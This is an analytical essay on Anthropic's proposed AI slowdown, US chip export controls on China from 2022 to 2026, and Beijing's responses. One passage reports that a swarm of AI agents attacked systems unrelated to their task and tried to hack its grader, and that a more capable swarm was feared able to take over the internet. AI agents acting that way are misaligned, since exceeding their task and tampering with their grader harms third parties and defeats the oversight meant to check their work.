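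The most direct argument is that autocratic states might use advanced AI for repression. Amodei gave this warning in a January 2026 essay, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. The critical article *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* recounts that the dangers he described included swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets and surveillance that would let a state see everything anyone does.

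Frontier models already have some military uses. As of June 2026, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran", according to *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Chinese agencies would presumably find such models just as useful. The reported placement also gives Beijing a reason to fear an American lead.

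In September Amodei argued that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" whether or not Chinese developers could control their models. If they couldn't, they would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they could, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this passage and objects that Amodei fears AI escaping human control but assumes that China's AI will obey Beijing. That criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei's argument covers both cases. Bauschard's better objection is that Amodei doesn't specify which capabilities China would have to lead in, or by how much. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers, so a higher score on a model index doesn't amount to military dominance. But China is strong in manufacturing, so it might need only a small lead in AI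 to gain a large military advantage.

Amodei wanted to restrict China's chips well before calling for a slowdown. In a January 2025 newspaper article, Amodei (2025) asked for "strong export controls". Soon afterwards, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to stay near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026). It is therefore hard to see the slowdown as a pretext for controls that Amodei had openly sought for 20 months. But Amodei wanted the controls for other reasons before proposing to use the extra time for safety.

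### The slowdown and the demands on China

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Two developments changed his mind. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which might outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

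Anthropic committed to the first step of the plan, which was to give outside evaluators continuous access, similar to that of employees, so they could check how it trained models as well as the finished products. Puel notes that no laboratory had made such a commitment unilaterally before, but calls the measures modest. The second step, coordination among companies in democracies, needs government support because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and Amodei stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance.

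According to Stan, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Without the machines, China would struggle to make its own advanced chips. Remote access lets Chinese developers rent computing power abroad without importing chips. The Global Times quoted Amodei as expecting the measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

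Anthropic had made much of this case in an earlier policy paper, which described two possible outcomes for 2028. Democracies would hold a commanding lead if Washington tightened its controls, or China would be close to the frontier if it did not. Anthropic cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories remained close to the frontier despite this because of smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation.

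### A lead as time for safety

The third security argument connects the slowdown to the restrictions. It has five steps:

1. The next models could be dangerous, and making them safe takes time.
2. If American companies take that time while Chinese developers carry on, the American lead shrinks.
3. Once the lead has gone, Chinese developers may build the dangerous models first, so the American delay will have prevented little.
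4. American companies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead.
5. Restrictions that slow Chinese developers make the lead last longer, which allows a longer slowdown.

In this argument, American restraint depends on restricting China. Suppose the American lead is seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers at full speed, the lead would last 14 months. The Americans would do seven months' worth of work in that time, gaining seven months for safety. If restrictions also slowed the Chinese by a quarter, the lead would last 28 months and the Americans would gain 14. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which, on these figures, a seven-month lead would not provide without the restrictions.

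Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the American lead in months understates the country's advantage. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. On this view, the United States could slow down now and still recover later.

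Parrack considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If three American companies split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only three times China's pooled total. The export controls might also fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The controls are not secure. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as undecided between bargaining over them with China and enforcing them strictly.

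A deeper problem is that the lead would run out after 14 or 28 months. American companies would then have to speed up again, unless the safety problem had been solved or China had agreed to slow down too. Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". The argument therefore depends on China eventually agreeing, but the measures it starts with make agreement less likely.

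### Beijing's answer

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News. He also called for AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had backed a slowdown over the same weekend, and Xinhua presented Guo's remarks as a response to all three men. His general wording left it unclear whether Beijing objected to the slowdown, the restrictions or both.

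The state press was more direct. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the Global Times editorial conceded that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but called it a "Cold War playbook" and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) made the same charge in its headline, accusing America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI.

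Accounts differ on what China's commerce ministry was responding to. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and comments that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. ABC News instead links the ministry's remarks to the American accusations about distillation.

Amodei was not speaking for the White House. On 13 September President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". But Washington already restricted chip sales to China, so it was most likely to carry out the part of Amodei's programme aimed at China. Chinese officials had some reason to pay more attention to the restrictions than to the offer of cooperation.

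Chinese researchers made more specific criticisms in the Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei and now directs research on robots in Shenzhen, complained that Amodei had put safety, national security and commercial interests "into the same framework". Liu argued that a company that persuades people AI will decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to compete. Liu still thought people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

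Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is fair evidence that they had not slowed down yet, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't under an agreement, since each had a commercial reason to wait for the others.

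Some Chinese developers feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that delaying training would achieve nothing because other companies' models would advance anyway. Liu concluded that there was "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", which is close to the second step of the American argument. Liu didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and especially didn't want Anthropic to control it.

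### The distillation dispute

Days before the essay appeared, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of using distillation to take capabilities from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This often costs less than developing the same skills independently, because the stronger model's maker has already paid for the research and training.

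The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

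The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. But that doesn't resolve the complaint about access. Anthropic has barred users in China since before the dispute, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Chhabra told the Senate. A Chinese company that trained on Claude's answers after that date would probably have obtained them against Anthropic's wishes. Whether this is theft or a breach of a supplier's terms is a separate question. The charge of monopoly is about whether a leading company should be able to set such terms.

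It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Neither side gave a measurement, and both have an interest in the answer.

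The indirect evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Efficient engineering or smuggled or rented chips could also explain how DeepSeek stays close with so little compute. Models that had mainly copied answers to familiar problems would do worse on the unpublished questions in Artificial Analysis's newer index, but so would models whose makers lacked chips.

Chinese developers' reliance on American outputs affects the argument for using a lead to buy time. If an American slowdown also slowed the developers who rely on those outputs, the lead would last longer than in the example above. Blocking distillation would hold China back at first, but it would also make China's later progress less dependent on America's. Someone who supports both an American slowdown and blocking distillation therefore can't count the full benefit of each.

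### Asking for cooperation and denial at once

Lizzi Lee asked what such cooperation would consist of, and there is no obvious answer in Amodei's plan. But the two demands aren't strictly contradictory. The United States signed arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union in the 1970s while the CoCom embargo on strategic goods was still in force. However, the two countries had roughly comparable nuclear arsenals, and the agreements didn't require the Soviet Union to accept a growing American lead.

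The best American reply is that pressure can make an agreement possible. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) accepts that China will never sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington use the threat of "throttling" China's AI through trade measures to win a mutual deal. China could then avoid the restrictions by accepting the same limits as the United States. An American could add that if China offered to slow down, with inspections to prove it, the third step of the argument for restrictions would be much weaker. Xi had visited Washington in late September, shortly before Salib's article appeared, and according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026), the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on slowing AI development.

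China's best reply is that Amodei's plan would require it to slow down more than the United States does. If the United States slowed down for safety by as much as it was ahead, it would use up its lead. But Amodei promises time for safety "without sacrificing" that lead, and expects the restrictions to widen it during "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important". A temporary disadvantage in that period could have permanent effects. Beijing could reasonably refuse those terms even if it believed that Amodei was sincere about the danger.

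The article on nationalism criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look threatening to the other. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Supporters of restrictions can answer that a Chinese lead would create the same danger in reverse, but this is an argument for keeping the gap small, not widening it.

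The two demands could be compatible if the restrictions eased as China accepted verified limits. But in the passages his Chinese critics quote, Amodei measures the restrictions' success by the size of the American lead, which gives China no way to end them by cooperating. The containment reading is therefore correct about the intended effect of the chip demands, whatever one thinks of the reasons for it. It doesn't fit the first step of the plan, which so far binds only Anthropic.

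## What the US chip controls of 2022 to 2026 show about intent

Amodei can only ask for chip restrictions, but the US government has imposed them since October 2022. Its rules are better evidence of American aims than any essay, because officials had to decide which chips to withhold, from whom, and when to make exceptions.

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had until then used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

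The sliding scale let China buy better chips each year as American chips improved. Under a fixed limit, the best chips China may buy stay the same while the best American chips keep improving.

### Limits on chips, 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set such a limit on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for China if a chip reached both of two thresholds. The threshold for processing power was 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The threshold for interconnect, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters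 because developers spread a large AI training run over thousands of chips, which must constantly share results.

The Bureau would refuse most license applications by default, whoever the buyer was. It also restricted the supply of chipmaking machines and American expertise to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. It justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens.

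Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower chip-to-chip links. The H800 had the same processing power as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but needed no export licence.

A year later the Bureau closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped interconnect and used two other measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is the 2022 measure of processing power with a clearer definition, and its limit stayed at 4,800. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

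The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the new measures were meant to stop companies from using many small chips in place of one restricted chip. Suppose a designer cuts an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of 1,600, far below the main limit, but its density is still 6, so it needs a licence. The Bureau also required notice before sales of somewhat weaker data-centre chips and exempted most gaming chips.

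The table applies these limits to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Licence |

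Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was just below 2,400, the level at which the notice requirement would have applied.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Every stack then in production exceeded the rule's threshold, a memory bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Two South Korean companies and one American company made almost all of this memory, and Chinese chip designers such as Huawei relied on it. The rule therefore restricted China's ability to make its own AI chips as well as to buy American ones.

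### The diffusion rule, H20 and H200

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created the country tiers that put India in the middle group. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for a narrower authorisation, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, were excluded. Without special authorisation, each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

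The Bureau's diffusion rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under export control for the first time. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the US government tightened its controls on China by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the July decision to a deal over Chinese rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

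The two governments made a more explicit exchange that autumn. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it, and China answered with controls on rare earths. In November the Bureau suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China suspended its controls in exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

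The largest relaxation came on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory can supply data to the processor, and it often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. Nvidia's H200 met both limits and had almost seven times the H20's TPP. However, the exporter had to show that American customers would not have to wait for chips, and could ship China no more than half as many as it sold for use in the United States. An American laboratory had to test each shipment, and the buyer had to screen its remote users. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post from a data-centre company, reports that the sales also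 carried a 25 per cent tariff.

The Bureau said these conditions would ensure that China's advanced computing did not exceed American "capabilities or supply capacity". It still wanted the United States to lead, but this goal is closer to the sliding scale Sullivan had rejected than to the largest possible lead.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't import. The Bureau had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese firms were legally renting Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

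On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued an interim rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Under the main test, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which would take around two years for a training run the size of GPT-4's. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary business software, but not for training a frontier model.

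At the same time, the Bureau formally repealed most of the diffusion rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Jakarta can import chips without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor needs one. Whatever the smuggling risk, the exemption gives American companies an advantage in countries that want their own AI industry.

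China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying American law to companies in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks. It complained that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing was accusing Washington of both suppressing its technology industry and breaking an understanding. Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit that same week.

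### Four possible purposes

These rules could serve at least four purposes, and each one predicts a different pattern.

| Purpose | What it predicts | Rules that fit best | Rules that fit worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying military use | Refusals for military buyers, licences for civilian ones | H200 conditions | Limits on all Chinese companies |
| Holding back Chinese AI in general | Limits that follow the needs of AI training, whoever the buyer is | October 2023, December 2024, November 2026 | H20 and H200 sales |
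| Buying time for AI safety | Safety conditions for buyers and a slower pace at home | The diffusion rule, in part | All the others |
| Commercial bargaining | Rules that loosen in return for money or concessions | H20 sales, the suspended ownership rule | Every rule from 2022 to 2024 |

The military explanation depends on whether officials can tell a civilian buyer from a military one. In 2022 the Bureau argued that they often couldn't, because the Chinese government deliberately combines civilian and military research. If so, refusing everyone is the only way to deny chips to the army. The H200 rule weakens this argument because it lets exporters satisfy the Bureau that a Chinese buyer's purpose is not military. If these checks work, the earlier blanket refusals went further than necessary, and if they don't, the United States is accepting a military risk in exchange for sales.

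Officials seem to have wanted to hold back Chinese AI as a whole. The Bureau's limits cover what large AI models need, including fast links between chips, memory and rented computing power. When Nvidia designed chips to stay just under a limit, officials treated this as a failure of the control. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She didn't limit the warning to military AI. But the exemptions for gaming chips and the November 2026 rule's exception for commercial recommendation software suggest that Washington was not trying to deny China computing in general.

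The rules give the least support to safety as a motive. To gain time to make AI safe, the United States could have asked foreign buyers to test their models or slowed its own developers, but no chip rule contains either measure. The diffusion rule comes closest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as rewarding countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations". These were mostly protections against theft and smuggling, though keeping a dangerous model's weights from criminals is also a safety measure. Amodei later argued for using a lead to gain time, which is a reason to keep the controls but doesn't show why officials introduced them.

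Bargaining explains much of US chip policy in 2025 and January 2026, but little before that. Biden's officials repeatedly told Beijing that national security controls were not negotiable. The November 2026 rule fits neither pattern neatly, because it might have been leverage for the Shenzhen summit but also had a domestic cause. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before. The rule could also help the Commerce Department answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*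 (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales, so there may be no single American intention.

### The official denials

American officials have denied that they want to contain China. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that Washington's security measures were not meant to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". A week later Sullivan rejected the Chinese charge of a "technology blockade" and called the chip controls tailored. In September 2023 Biden said, "I don't want to contain China." The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* quoted Raimondo as saying that the new rule kept a "clear focus on military applications".

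Sullivan's two statements can be reconciled, because a government can try to stay as far ahead as possible in a few technologies without trying to make its rival poorer. American companies continued to sell China aircraft, medicines and ordinary chips. Sullivan later described Biden's policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

But the distinction is hard to maintain for AI. If AI is a general source of growth, as Chinese officials and many American ones believe, holding back a country's AI also holds back its economy. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule also cites a law under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under that definition, Chinese technological success is a security problem even if it has no military use. The denials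 are believable about China's economy as a whole, but Yellen's words about technological modernisation are inconsistent with the rules on advanced chips.

### What the controls did to China

The containment reading is also about effects, and the clearest effect is on compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and Introl claims that the controls have widened this gap. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, which accounts for part of the gap. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad have weakened the controls' effect. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

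Critics argue that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their main competitor. Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent in four years. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Nvidia did lose market share, and Beijing later added to the loss by discouraging purchases of the chips that Washington allowed. China also spent nearly $50 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, more than any other country, partly to stockpile them in case of further controls.

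Chinese production has not filled the gap so far. Huawei surprised Washington in August 2023 with a phone containing an advanced Chinese-made processor. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei was reportedly planning to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, which would still be small next to Nvidia's output, according to the estimate Anthropic cited. The critics may still be right about the longer term, since a protected market gives Chinese firms customers and a reason to improve.

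The effect on models is much harder to measure. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Yet DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the leading American models in December 2024. Supporters of controls attribute this to a loophole that stayed open for a year, while critics say it proves that shortages force engineers to be efficient. Both explanations could be true. The cluster would have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a data centre's supplier would now need a licence for a Chinese company to rent an equivalent one abroad.

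Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls. New chips take a year or more to affect models, because companies have to install them and then train on them. The wider gap in 2026 might therefore be a delayed result of the limits set in 2023, or it might equally be the result of American spending. The controls have probably set China back some months in AI, but it is still second in the world.

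### From export controls to an agreed limit

The record supports the containment reading of the controls on China in that, from 2022 to 2024, the United States deliberately tried to keep China behind in advanced computing and AI, including civilian AI. In November 2026 it returned to that approach for rented chips. The H20 and H200 decisions show that it was also willing to give up part of the lead for money or concessions. The evidence that Washington wants to hold back developing countries in general is much weaker. The diffusion rule and the licences for Brazil and Indonesia restricted them, but mainly because they were possible routes to China.

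The chip controls do not establish the motive behind an agreed limit on frontier AI. Unlike an export control, a limit on training would bind the leading American companies too, so a government that wanted only the largest possible lead would have little reason to sign one. Many of the proposals for a pause or a ceiling also come from researchers and campaigners who had no part in the chip rules, which trade and security officials wrote.

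The chip rules give Beijing good reason to examine the terms of any limit on AI closely. American officials lowered or redefined their thresholds whenever China found a way to build strong AI beneath them, and they could try the same with a treaty. A limit that left the export controls in place, or that let Washington change the threshold alone, would be hard to distinguish from the policy Sullivan announced in 2022. In 2025 the United States was willing to suspend an export rule in exchange for rare earths, but it has not yet offered to relax one in exchange for limits on frontier AI that would bind both countries.

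## Are the claims sincere or a bargaining position?

The US chip export controls of 2022 to 2024 give Chinese officials good grounds for saying that Washington wants to keep China behind, but they might still say it mainly to get better terms. A negotiator who thought they were bargaining would offer them something in return for accepting a limit on AI, and expect them to drop the objection. If the negotiator thought they were sincere, the limit would have to change.

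### What sincerity means for a state

A government is made up of many people, so it can't be sincere in quite the same way as a person. Here, its claim counts as sincere if the officials who set policy believe it, would act on it even when doing so was disadvantageous, and would still hold it if their country's interests changed. The last condition is the hardest to check because a country that is short of a technology benefits from a rule against withholding it. Its support for the rule is weak evidence of sincerity until it has technology of its own that it could withhold.

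Chinese officials may believe that chip controls are unjust and also find that saying so wins support at the UN. Showing that a claim helps China therefore doesn't show that its officials disbelieve it.

Officials could also believe one of their claims and not another. For instance, they might be sure that Washington wants to contain China but not accept a right to AI that would bind China too.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

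Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such statements often fail to convince. Each side in a dispute knows better than its opponent what it would settle for and can gain by exaggerating its determination. Both sides know this, so they discount each other's statements.

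In a 1997 article, Fearon described two ways for a government to make its signals more believable. It can sink costs by using resources it won't get back, as when it moves an army to a border, or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be damaging to break later. A government that was only pretending would be less willing to do either.

Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is something a government does to convey a message, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers think is closely connected to a government's real abilities or intentions, such as what officials tell each other in private. Governments can fake an index too, but only if they know others are watching for it.

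A state's sacrifices can be better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a state is sincere, and its foreign ministry then condemns a new American chip rule. A sincere state and a posturing one would be equally likely to do that, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however often the ministry repeats the condemnation. Next, the state makes a sacrifice that a sincere state would be three times as likely to make. The odds rise to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance of sincerity.

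Nobody can measure such ratios for China, but it is possible to say roughly what each possibility predicts.

| Evidence | If officials mean it | If they are mainly bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Statements over time and to different audiences | Much the same everywhere | Fitted to what each audience can offer |
| Debate in Chinese | Agrees with public statements | Differs from them |
| Conduct at a cost | They give up something valuable | They act only when it is free |
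| Treatment of others when China has the advantage | The restraint they ask of Washington | The controls they condemn |
| Practice at home | Rules that enforce their pledges | Pledges without enforcement |

### Statements to different audiences

Chinese officials have been consistent on export controls. In October 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security after Washington blacklisted more Chinese companies. In July 2026, the ministry objected to the "politicizing and instrumentalising" of technology when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry repeated the charge of overstretching on 12 November 2026 and called China's position on American chips "consistent", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression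 of Chinese institutions* (2026).

People in China made the same complaint in private. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Several Chinese contacts said export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance, and their most frequent request was for Washington to take companies off its lists. But they were talking to American visitors, and a state using the complaint as a bargaining position would have repeated it to that audience too. Alibaba and Tencent were also lobbying against their own listings.

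China has invoked the right to develop AI less consistently than it has complained about controls. The right appears in the 2023 Initiative but not in Xi's 2026 speech in Shanghai, which suggests that officials treat it as more negotiable than the complaint.

### What people say in Chinese

Leaders' remarks to their own officials and scientists are better evidence of what they believe, because they have less reason to tailor them to foreign audiences. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors, as Kristy Loke recounts in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Xi told officials from across the country that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the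 internet. Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026) reports that, that spring, a top official said China must "withstand any containment or suppression" and the government blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese AI start-up Manus. China's leaders appear to believe both that AI drives growth and that foreigners will try to keep it from China.

Chinese readers don't automatically see warnings about AI as part of an effort to contain China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. Of these sources, 85 per cent took no position on the essay they described, and only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays discuss it at length. One popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant" in its summary of his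 January 2026 essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Several sources cut or softened such passages, and Duff attributes this mostly to individual editors' choices.

Duff concludes that the Chinese state had no coherent narrative about transformative AI. The government apparently hadn't promoted the idea that AI safety is a containment plot, as it could have done if it had wanted the public to believe it. However, Duff's study appeared in May 2026, four months before the state press attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown. By June, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) had already noted that observers connected Anthropic's proposal for a pause with its plans to sell shares.

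Chinese engineers had a more mixed reaction to an article by Amodei about restricting China. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports that many thought he wasn't entirely wrong but had left out important facts. One complained that American executives' calls for restrictions were no longer about technology but about "picking sides". Engineers aren't negotiating a treaty, so their resentment of the demands for chip restrictions is probably sincere.

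Censorship of political argument seriously limits what the Chinese debate can show about sincerity. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the debate's quietness to "control, not consent". Agreement between newspapers and ministries may show only that editors know what they can print, so a Global Times editorial that agrees with the foreign ministry adds almost no evidence. The study's neutral summaries are more informative because they depart from the official line.

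### Turning away Nvidia's chips

China's largest relevant sacrifice has been to refuse chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. In January 2026, as the Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing asked some Chinese companies to halt their orders, according to Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026). In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all. The officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors.

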